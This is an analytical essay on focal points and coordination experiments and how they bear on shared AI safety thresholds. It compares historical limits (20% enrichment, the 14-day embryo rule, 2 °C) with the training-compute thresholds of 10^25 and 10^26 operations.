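Another explanation also fitted much of the same evidence. Each player may assume that the partner chooses at random, and make the best reply to that. A player who has described the options as "a 10" and "the 9" would then also choose the 9. Bardsley and Ule (2017) note in *Focal points revisited* that two research teams had observed essentially the same behaviour, people choosing the one distinctively shaded segment of a disc, but had interpreted it as evidence for different theories.

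Their own experiment used a game in which the two explanations come apart. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and if they don't, both lose the larger of the two. The best plan for a team is for both to choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, a player who chooses *k* expects

(−*k*²/2 + 5*k*/2 − 55)/10,

which is highest at 2 and 3, where the expected loss is 5.2 units, compared with 8 units for choosing 10. People who were only guarding against a random partner should therefore have chosen 2 or 3. The commonest behaviour was instead what team reasoning predicts, although there was a good deal of variation that neither theory explained. Harder versions of the game produced a little more of the cautious behaviour.

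What puts people into this team frame is less clear. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) tested a manipulation meant to increase players' sense of belonging to the same group, but it did not have the expected effect. Players who felt closer to their partner chose more like team reasoners, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

The theories predict different shared definitions of danger. If organisations reason in levels, they will settle on the definition that most of them would have chosen anyway, but if they reason as a team, they may settle on a definition because it is the only one of its kind, even if none of them would have chosen it alone.

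### When the players prefer different matches

In all these games, the players had the same interests. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes the power of labels in such games as well established. Schelling's mixed-motive puzzles suggested that labels also work when interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this with much smaller payoff differences in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008).

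In one game, people imagined trying to choose the same building as a University of Chicago student. The options were the Sears Tower, then the tallest building in the United States, and the little-known AT&T Building. With equal payoffs, about nine in ten chose the Sears Tower. Most of this agreement disappeared when one player would get $101 instead of $100 if both chose one building, and the other player would get the extra dollar if both chose the other.

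They then ran games for real money with the plainer labels X and Y. In the unequal versions, if both players chose X, player A received $5 and player B received slightly or much more, depending on the version. If both chose Y, the amounts were reversed.

| Payoffs to the two players in a match | A's choosing X | B's choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
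| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference between the partners' payoffs cut the chance of a match from 64% to 38%, which is worse than tossing coins. Greed does not explain the drop, because most players chose the option that paid their partner more, and pairs failed to match when both gave way. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose the option that paid themselves more, and pairs failed to match because both insisted.

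Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal by levels of reasoning. Suppose a player expects an unthinking partner to lean slightly towards the option that pays the partner more, choosing it 52% of the time. Giving way is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. If the player's own preferred match pays $5.10, insisting is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so it is better to give way. If it pays $6, insisting is worth $2.88, so it is better to insist. Both players reason this way about the payoffs instead of using the label X, so they both give way or both insist, and fail to match in either case.

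Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the amount of money at stake in coordination games with equal and unequal payoffs. Larger stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, the stakes made no difference, and people matched about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

A label can also fail when players have no conflict of interest, if matching on it pays both of them less. Gächter and colleagues showed their officer candidates a pie with three slices, one of which stood out because it was white. When all three slices paid the same, two strangers in the first wave would have matched about 52% of the time. When the white slice paid both players less than the others did, the figure fell to between 33% and 35%, close to the 33% expected by chance. The candidates would have earned more by all choosing the white slice than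 by scattering over the other two. The failure is not universal, since people facing a similar problem in Amsterdam chose the odd 9 among the 10s. But Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) found a similar pattern in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*. Players were less likely to reason collectively when the option that was best for the pair paid less than the options they could not tell apart. A definition that is easy to find but slightly worse for everyone may have the same trouble.

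Some experiments with conflicting interests have been more favorable to Schelling. In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) showed two players a table with valuable discs on it and a home square for each player. Each player separately claimed discs. Both kept what they had claimed unless any claims overlapped, in which case both got nothing. A disc's position did not affect its value, but players tended to claim the discs nearest to their own square, and did better than in games without such a cue. This held even when the nearest discs gave one player more than the other, though the cue had a weaker effect than in games with equal payoffs.

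The kind of cue probably explains much of the difference. The letter X stands out a little from Y, but that doesn't indicate who should get the better share, so players who care about shares look to the payoffs and find two rules, "take mine" and "let the other have it". Closeness, by contrast, gives players a rule for who gets what, in which the closer player claims the larger disc and the other leaves it alone, much as with ordinary ideas of property. The experiments also differ in how they display the payoffs and how many options players have, so this explanation remains a reasoned guess.

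If it is right, some labels in AI policy are more fragile than others. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations stands out, as the letter X does, but it gives a developer who would lose by it no reason to give way. A rule requiring the company that trained a model, rather than the company that rents it, to report the model's accidents is more like the disc and the nearest square, because it assigns the duty to the party that already seems responsible for the problem.

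### Equal shares and competing ideas of fairness

Most of Schelling's respondents split $100 equally, and later experiments leave little doubt that equal division is a powerful focal point. It is harder to say why, since some people choose it because they expect the other person to, and others because they think it is right. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* therefore distinguishes between focal points based on payoffs and those based on labels.

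Isoni and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested the two kinds against each other. They used the bargaining table again, but now the players could see each other's claims and change their own until a deadline. In some games the positions of the discs pointed to a division that was unequal or left some discs unclaimed. The players mostly ignored the positions and agreed on a division that wasted nothing and was as equal as possible. When two divisions met that standard equally well, for example because an odd disc had to go to one player, they often used position to choose between them. Position therefore affected who earned more, but mainly in these cases.

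People can also disagree about what should be equal. In an earlier experiment, Roth and Murnighan (1982, *The Role of Information in Bargaining*) had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they failed to agree before time ran out, neither got anything. A pair could equalize their chances of winning by taking 50 tickets each, or equalize their expected winnings at $4 each by giving 20 tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other.

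Agreements clustered around these two divisions, depending on what the players knew. If the player with the $5 prize did not know about the $20 prize, the pair usually settled close to 50 tickets each. If that player did know, agreements moved towards equal winnings, and the player with the larger prize got roughly a third of the tickets on average. More pairs also failed to agree. Each side could point to an equal split that favoured it, and neither was obviously unreasonable.

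Faillo and colleagues found a weaker form of the same effect when players could not talk. These players were more likely to reason collectively if the best outcome for the pair was also more equal than the alternatives.

AI developers may end up in the same position as Roth and Murnighan's players. Two developers can agree that a rule should treat them equally, while one wants the same threshold for every company and the other wants the same burden relative to size. A fixed threshold is easier to state, but a small developer that knows how little the rule costs its larger rival can argue from an equally simple principle. Learning more about each other's costs could therefore make agreement less likely.

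### Large groups and the worst equilibrium

In the games so far, the risk was that two people would fail to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) showed that the members of a group can coordinate and still settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached. Bornstein et al. (2002) call this result one of the clearest examples of coordination failure.

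Between 14 and 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Each person's payoff in cents was

60 + 20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 10 × (the person's own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Each of the seven outcomes in which everyone chose the same number is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching to a higher or lower one. All players prefer the equilibria with higher numbers, so their interests don't conflict.

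Seven groups, with 107 people in total, played ten rounds and saw the lowest choice in their group after each. In the first round about a third chose 7, and hardly anyone chose 1. But the lowest choice in each group was 4 or less, so the people who had chosen 7 lost money and then chose lower numbers. Within a few rounds the lowest choice was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round nearly three-quarters of the players were choosing 1.

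This game extends the earlier one between a strict and a loose definition to more players and more levels, and the required confidence again rises with group size. To choose 7, someone deciding only between 7 and 1, and expecting the others to do the same, needs to be more than 50% confident that a single partner will choose 7, but more than 95% confident in each of 14 others choosing independently. Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7 and stayed there.

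A successful precedent did not keep the large groups choosing high numbers either. Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number for several rounds, and nearly everyone moved to 7. When they restored the cost, the minimum fell to 1 again. On Lewis's account, the recent success should have stood out to the players. It may have, but each player also had to consider that someone else might choose a lower number to save money, and one such person was enough to bring down the minimum.

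A shared AI safety standard that is only as good as its weakest follower has the same structure as this game, and its followers may not keep to the highest level even though it is the salient choice.

In Bornstein et al.'s experiment, competition between groups led people to choose higher numbers. Groups of seven competed, and the members of a group were paid only if their minimum was higher than the other group's, with half pay for a tie. Showing a group the other group's minimum, with no prize for beating it, did not have this effect. If that carries over to companies, publishing a comparison of their safety standards will do little unless the stricter ones gain something from it.

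### Language models playing the same games

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, with 90 runs for each question. When trying to coordinate in the Amsterdam games, the models matched each other's answers about as often as people did. In the Nottingham games, people did clearly better. The models tended to choose middle or otherwise central options and missed answers that depended on shared culture. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

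The models' advantage over people was largest when the instruction was simply to pick an option. This calls for caution about the other results, because models trained on similar text may give the same answer without trying to match, just as people who all like roses will. More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, one model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list, even though another copy would see the list in a different random order. This suggests that coordinating is a different skill from reasoning hard about a problem alone. The main analysis covers open-weight models well behind the best ones available by late 2026, so current systems may do better.

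### What carries over to AI developers

The players in these experiments were mostly students who had a few dollars at stake and could not talk to each other. A handful of companies and governments that know each other well and choose repeatedly, with billions at stake, might coordinate better.

AI developers should find it easier to coordinate because they are few and meet repeatedly. The pairs who played Van Huyck's game together mostly reached the best outcome, and a group of four needs much less mutual confidence than a group of 15. But developers revise their safety policies over months or years, so they get far fewer rounds in which to learn, and one bad round could do lasting harm.

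Parravano and Poulsen found that higher stakes helped players coordinate only when they did not care which match they reached. Developers usually do care, because a compute threshold or a test for biological risk will burden some of them more than others. The evidence therefore applies better to the parts of a definition that burden everyone about equally, such as the names of risk categories or the format of a report, than to the number that decides whose models a rule covers. Nobody has run these games for amounts that could threaten a company, so applying the results even to the more neutral parts is an extrapolation.

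Knowing the other side well has mixed effects. Gächter and colleagues paired some of the officer candidates with a classmate they had lived and trained with, and others with a stranger. When asked to write a year, 65% of those paired with classmates in the first wave chose the current one, compared with 48% of those paired with strangers, but there was no such benefit in the second wave. On the pie with equal slices, familiarity lowered the chance of a match in the first wave from 52% to 40%. People who share a history have more things that might be obvious to both of them. The same may be true of AI developers whose staff have worked together, read the same papers and moved between companies.

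Experiments suggest that the effect of developers' public statements depends on how many developers make them. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross let players in a mixed-motive game send a message about what they intended to do. Without messages, pairs matched 48% of the time. When only one player could send a message, they matched 95% of the time, mostly on that player's preferred outcome. When both could, they often announced different things and matched only 55% of the time. In a later experiment, the same economists used a game that resembles the choice between a strict and a loose definition, and messages from both players worked much better than a message from one, because each player needed reassurance about the other. The first developer to publish a threshold may therefore settle which one the others use, but persuading them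 to adopt a strict one probably requires several developers to make statements.

The experiments also differ from AI policy in other ways. The experimenter wrote the list of options, and players could not add to it or rename anything. Companies and legislators write their own definitions, and a company that dislikes the obvious one can propose a variant that suits it better. Choosing a label such as X or "rose" also had no consequences beyond the match, while a definition of danger affects which models people build and who gets hurt. Organisations should therefore sometimes refuse to match others' definitions.

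Participants in the laboratory experiments also earned nothing for a partial match. By contrast, two companies whose definitions of biological risk agree on novices but not on experts can still compare some test results and share some warnings. These partial benefits make a failure to match less harmful than in the experiments, but they also weaken the pressure to converge, and companies may settle for definitions that only partly overlap.

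## Shared limits in nuclear, embryo and climate policy, 1970s–2021

Three limits from other policy fields have become widely shared: 20% enrichment for uranium, 14 days for research on human embryos, and 2 °C of global warming. Each is a point on a continuous scale, unlike the non-use of nuclear weapons, and Schelling expected limits on such scales to be hard to share. Because all three spread, they can show how a limit works once it is familiar, but not how often obvious limits fail to spread.

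### Twenty per cent enrichment

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to above 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, sets the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%. Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced the 20% figure to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

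The United States wanted to export research reactors, and a policy directive required their fuel to be "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially decided what that meant. On advice from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Hafstad considered uranium at 10% "safe in any quantity". For higher enrichments, he estimated the smallest amount that could produce a one-kiloton explosion as

2 / *C*^1.7 kilograms,

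where *C* is the fraction of uranium-235. This gives 2 kg for pure uranium-235 and 31 kg for uranium at 20%. Hafstad therefore proposed a rule with two parts. A country could hold any amount of uranium up to 10%, but between 10% and 20% it could hold only as much as the formula allowed. The upper figure was a compromise with performance: a reactor running on 20% fuel needed only about 20–25% more uranium-235 than American reactors did with weapon-grade fuel.

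The cap on quantity soon disappeared. American companies sold larger reactors than Hafstad had expected, and a typical core held 20–30 kg of 20% uranium, so a country with one reactor could pass the cap when it refuelled. In 1958 the United States also dropped the enrichment limit and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. That year, worried about proliferation, it started a programme to move research reactors to low-enriched fuel, which revived the 20% limit but not the 31 kg cap. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA called 20% a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, which Moore (2025) discusses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, used the same threshold that year.

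The percentage survived a gap of twenty years and the formula did not, which fits the prediction that simple limits outlast complex ones. But the cap was also bad for business, and might have failed even if it had been simple. Salience may explain why the limit was a round 20% rather than 18% or 23%, but it doesn't explain why 20% was chosen over 10%, which is just as round and which Hafstad thought safer. The number spread first because an important supplier had chosen it, and then through international bodies.

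Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, later gave the limit a better technical defence. Less-enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium inside the reactor, and plutonium is also a weapon material. Glaser therefore counted both the fresh uranium a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up in its used fuel, and found that an enrichment just below 20% keeps the overall risk lowest. This argument applies to research reactors, and other kinds need separate calculations.

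### Fourteen days

In 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), an advisory board to the US health department proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* (2018) notes that this seemed more than enough time, because keeping embryos alive at all was still a challenge. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984.

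The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) described development as a continuous process in which no part matters more than another. It nevertheless concluded that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The British Medical Association favoured a limit of 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17, when early neural development begins. People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered could defend 22 or 23 days, when the neural tube begins to close. The committee chose 14 because the primitive streak, which marks the beginning of an individual embryo's development, appears at about day 15.

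Parliament used both the streak and the number in the 1990 Act, which forbids keeping an embryo after the streak appears and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, explained in a 2017 paper that this gave a precise legal meaning to an ambiguous biological term. In an essay published the same year, Warnock wrote that if the rule had been based on developmental stage, a researcher accused of breaking it could have argued that the embryo was developing unusually slowly. Each case would then have needed expert investigation, whereas "everyone can count up to 14". She admitted that the number might have been slightly different. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she called the fixed limit the only reason that the proposals got through Parliament. She was defending her own rule more than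 thirty years later, but her explanation matches the prediction that people can maintain a limit more easily if they can all check it.

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research uses some version of the 14-day limit. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) lists Britain, Australia and China among them. Copying probably explains most of this agreement, since the two original reports, from an American board and the Warnock committee, were public. It is less clear why those two reports agree. Warnock wrote that her committee had "no precedents to guide us", although the American board had proposed the same limit five years earlier. The committee may have borrowed the limit, or both groups may have chosen it because of the same biological landmark.

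It is also hard to say how well the rule matches the danger, because people disagree about what the danger is. The 14-day limit leaves a wide margin for anyone concerned about pain, but none for anyone who believes that an embryo deserves full protection from the moment of fertilisation, since the rule allows research during those 14 days. Prospect's *Should the 14-day limit on embryo research be extended?* describes the rule as a pragmatic compromise without a firm scientific rationale.

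For decades the limit did not hold researchers back in practice because, according to Warnock, nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016. That year a British team and an American team approached the limit and stopped. The British team had to obey the law, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (2021) says that both stopped out of respect for an international norm. The American team's decision is the best evidence that the limit could restrain people without a legal penalty, although the team may also have feared losing funding or public support.

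### Two degrees

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traced the climate limit to the economist William Nordhaus. In the 1970s he suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He supplied no data and called his method of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten making the suggestion.

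An international advisory group revived the 2 °C figure in 1990 with a different argument, that the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly above it. In 1995 a German government advisory council calculated the same limit from past temperatures. The council took the highest average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, 16.1 °C, and added a tolerance of 0.5 °C. The global average was then 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 °C of further warming. Adding the 0.7 °C that had already occurred gave a limit of 2 °C. The result depended on the tolerance, which was a judgement. Without it the limit would have been 1.5 °C, and with a tolerance of 1 °C it would have been 2.5 °C.

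The limit then spread through politics. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, later the council's chairman, convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. European Union ministers adopted the limit in 1996, and the G8 governments and the Copenhagen climate conference referred to it in 2009 as a "scientific view". Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) argue in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no such scientific view exists. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. Different dangers also imply different limits. Jaeger and Jaeger cite simulations in which keeping warming below 2.5 °C could prevent the breakdown of a major Atlantic current, and studies of sea level that imply a much stricter limit. Nordhaus later weighed costs against benefits, and his best path allowed about 3.5 °C.

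Jaeger and Jaeger concluded that the 2 °C limit is best understood as a focal point, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. People grasp temperature more easily than parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 2 is a simpler number than 1.5. Their argument is one of the few direct applications of Schelling's idea to a policy limit. The history gives it some support, because the number stayed the same as the arguments for it changed from natural variation to catastrophe to costs and benefits.

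However, governments were copying and negotiating, not guessing what the others would choose. Jaeger and Jaeger also wrote after 2 °C had become the accepted limit, and their claim that it was a "much better focal point" than 1.5 °C was soon tested. Negotiators discussed 1.5 °C at Cancun, a year after Copenhagen, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 kept 2 °C but added an aim of pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5 °C.

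### When people know where the danger begins

An experiment may help explain why governments settled on a definite number that scientists couldn't justify. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to avoid a danger point, every member lost €15.

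Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips. For the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

The width of the range changes the game. Suppose a group's total already lies within it. One more €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the five cents it returns. If the range is *W* chips wide, the chip reduces the buyer's chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, so it is worth buying only if

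15/*W* ≥ 0.95, or *W* ≤ 15.8.

When the range is narrower, the students face a coordination game, with one equilibrium where they avoid the danger and another where they contribute nothing. When the range is wider, they face a prisoner's dilemma, although the group would still do best by reaching the top of the range.

| Danger point, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
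|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the six other groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Every group lost when the range was only ten chips wider, so the results changed at the point the theory predicted.

Hurlstone and colleagues tried a longer game, in which 240 people in groups of six contributed over ten rounds. For most groups, the danger point could initially lie anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed this range. Narrowing it to $108–132 encouraged cooperation, though not reliably, while a range of $84–156 did not. Hurlstone and colleagues also note earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain danger point than when facing none.

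If governments all believe that danger begins at 2 °C, their position resembles the game with a known danger point. If they acknowledged that it might begin anywhere across several degrees, their position would resemble the game in which the danger point could fall anywhere in a wide range. They therefore have a reason to prefer a definite limit, even if it is less accurate.

But the experiments tested real danger points, and announcing a limit doesn't make the real danger point more certain. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could have agreed to treat the top of the range as their target. They exchanged proposals and pledges, but in the two widest ranges most gave less than they had pledged. A definite line should therefore help most when people believe it marks the danger, or when crossing it carries a separate penalty. As an example of such a penalty, Barrett and Dannenberg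 point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Adoption against accuracy

Suppose AI developers are choosing the capability level at which safeguards begin. Danger starts somewhere between 60 and 100 on a scale, with each point equally likely, and safeguards help only if they begin below that point. A familiar threshold at 80 would be adopted by 90% of developers, and a stricter one at 65 by 40%. These numbers are illustrative.

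| | Danger begins between 60 and 100 | Danger begins between 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Line at 80, 90% adopt** | 50% × 90% = 45% | 0% × 90% = 0% |
| **Line at 65, 40% adopt** | 87.5% × 40% = 35% | 37.5% × 40% = 15% |

At first the familiar line protects in 45% of cases and the stricter one in 35%. The stricter line would need more than 51% adoption to do better. Adoption matters even more if one careless developer could cause a disaster. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that they all adopt the familiar line is about 35%, compared with about 0.01% for the stricter one.

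Suppose new techniques make models dangerous at lower levels, so that danger begins between 40 and 80. If the lines stay where they are, the familiar one protects nobody, while the stricter one still protects in 15% of cases. The familiar line loses its advantage much earlier, when the range has fallen by 8 points and each line protects in 27% of cases. Throughout, 90% of developers would still follow the familiar line, so a regulator who measured only compliance would not notice the loss of protection.

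Developers could also use both lines. If 40% adopt the stricter line and another 50% keep the familiar one, the two lines together provide protection in 60% of the original cases, more than either would alone. The Paris Agreement similarly pairs two temperature limits. Using both lines works only if the stricter one does not weaken commitment to the familiar one.

### How familiar lines become unsafe

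A limit may be too high from the start, and long use can make it look like a finding rather than a compromise. Hafstad thought that uranium enriched to 20% was acceptable only in small quantities, but later officials kept the percentage and forgot the condition. The IAEA came to classify all uranium below 20% as unusable in an explosive without further processing. Brown and Glaser observe that this classification is not entirely consistent with Hafstad's analysis.

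A measured quantity can also become a worse proxy for the danger over time, as may be happening with training compute. Enrichment was a reasonable proxy while reactors used kilograms of fuel, but it is a worse one when they use tons. In climate policy, analysts once treated a carbon dioxide concentration of about 550 parts per million as roughly equivalent to 2 °C of warming, but later studies found that it would probably bring considerably more. In embryo research, scientists can now build "model embryos" from cells without fertilising an egg, so a limit counted in days from fertilisation has no starting point for them. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, treats these as needing their own limits.

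A limit can also encourage people to go right up to it. Hafstad expected that most foreign reactors could manage with 10% uranium if necessary, but many customers soon preferred the maximum of 20%. The same is happening with new power reactors. In a 2024 analysis in *Science*, summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kemp and colleagues warned that many new designs would use fuel enriched to just below 20%, the riskiest part of the permitted range. Two American demonstration plants plan to use several tons of such fuel. One metric ton is more than thirty times what Hafstad would have allowed a whole country. Yet according to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, neither American nor international rules put this fuel in the highest security category, however much is in one place.

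People who have designed technology around a limit will resist changing it. Kemp and colleagues proposed lowering the civilian enrichment limit to 10% or 12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the evidence of danger unconvincing and objected that the proposal almost completely ignored the harm to useful technology. They may be right about the balance of risks and benefits, but every reactor designed for fuel just below 20% increases the harm a lower limit would do, and so strengthens the case against one.

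Resistance to changing a limit can also keep a cautious one in place. In 2017, Warnock opposed extending the limit on embryo research, even though she accepted that scientists could learn a surprising amount from two or three more days. She feared that any change would reopen the political fight over whether to permit the research at all.

### Moving a line that people already share

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed its ban on growing embryos beyond 14 days without setting a new time limit. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* explains that the revised guidelines may allow longer research after specialised review, if local law permits it and the public supports it. The society also split its "prohibited" category in two. According to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, some activities are now classed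 as "currently not permitted". The word "currently" implies that these bans may be temporary.

A case-by-case rule can fit the facts better, but it gives people no single point to converge on. There are now several proposed replacements for the 14-day limit. Greely proposed allowing research during the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, a period from which researchers would otherwise find it very difficult to obtain embryos. Britain's fertility regulator recommended 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, with a separate, enforceable limit for each project that goes beyond 14.

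Greely attributes some of the resistance to change to the lack of a generally satisfactory replacement. Schelling's theory would predict this, because people who agree that the old line is wrong may still keep it if they cannot agree on a new one. Climate negotiators avoided the problem by adding 1.5 °C without removing 2 °C, and the United States avoided it in 1978 by returning to a number it had used before.

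Supporters of an imperfect line can reply that it still does more good than a better one that few people adopt. Jaeger and Jaeger argue that a city can set a speed limit of 50 km/h, enforce it and learn from the results without first proving that it is the best limit. Warnock's rule partly supports this argument, since a more exact limit might have left Britain with no law on embryo research, or with a complete ban. The familiar line is also better in the illustrative example until the danger moves. But the argument depends on being able to learn in time. A city has enough road accidents to learn from them that its speed limit is too high, but a catastrophe may be the first clear evidence that a limit on a catastrophic risk is too high.

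## Training compute as the first shared threshold, 2023–2026

Training compute, like uranium enrichment and global temperature, is a single number that tracks a danger only roughly. Governments began writing compute thresholds into AI rules in 2023, and the two main ones soon became 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union.

### "Big" and "Shut it all down"

In an early forum post, a writer drew on Schelling's 2005 lecture on nuclear weapons to ask what the equivalent bright line would be for AI. The writer had no firm answer but suggested "Big". The models behind the most striking progress were all large. Someone with no expertise and no access to a model can still ask how big it is, and a truthful answer gives some idea of the danger. It might also turn out that nobody can build a dangerous system below a certain size.

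"Big" indicates a direction but sets no threshold. A later post, *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, argued that this is a serious flaw, because policies lose detail as they pass from person to person and only about five words survive. Anyone who hears a garbled version of "Shut it all down" can work out the original, but companies and others with something to gain can bend the condition in "Shut it all down if we see evidence of deception". A compute cap has a similar weakness, because anyone can ask why it is set at this number and not another, until the number becomes so familiar that people stop asking. The post called a number that familiar a "Schelling number".

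One commenter replied that the order is usually reversed, with an idea spreading first and people then coordinating around it without much reflection. The history of compute thresholds fits the commenter's account better. It also shows that a salient option is only useful to people who would all accept it. A complete stop is simple and differs in kind from every other option, so on Schelling's reasoning it should have beaten any compute figure, but the governments writing AI rules wanted development to continue.

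### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it processes). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six.

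A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nine times the EU's line and 10% below the American one. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it past both.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for this model could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁶. Its developer could be sure that the model was above the EU threshold, but not that it was below the American one.

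The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. If all its parameters had been active, it would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵.

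Developers can instead calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. At half their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days and 10²⁶ in about 23 days. An inspector could check such a figure against a data centre's records without seeing the model.

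### How 10²⁶ outlived the order that introduced it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both were interim figures that the Commerce Department could replace. The main threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office.

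California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law about the largest, most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model but drops the cost test and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature used 10²⁶ in its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

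The states almost certainly copied their compute threshold from the executive order. SB 53 repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and a legislator starting from scratch would have had little reason to mention integers.

The origin of the order's own figure is less certain. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the European negotiations, points to a prominent paper of July 2023 on managing the risks of frontier models. The paper described "one simple approach", covering any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and gave 10²⁶ as an example. The executive order followed three months later. The two figures therefore most likely have a common source, although the order doesn't explain the choice. If so, an illustrative figure became law in two states within about two and a half years. The example may have been a power of ten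 because such numbers are salient, but the figure then spread mostly through copying.

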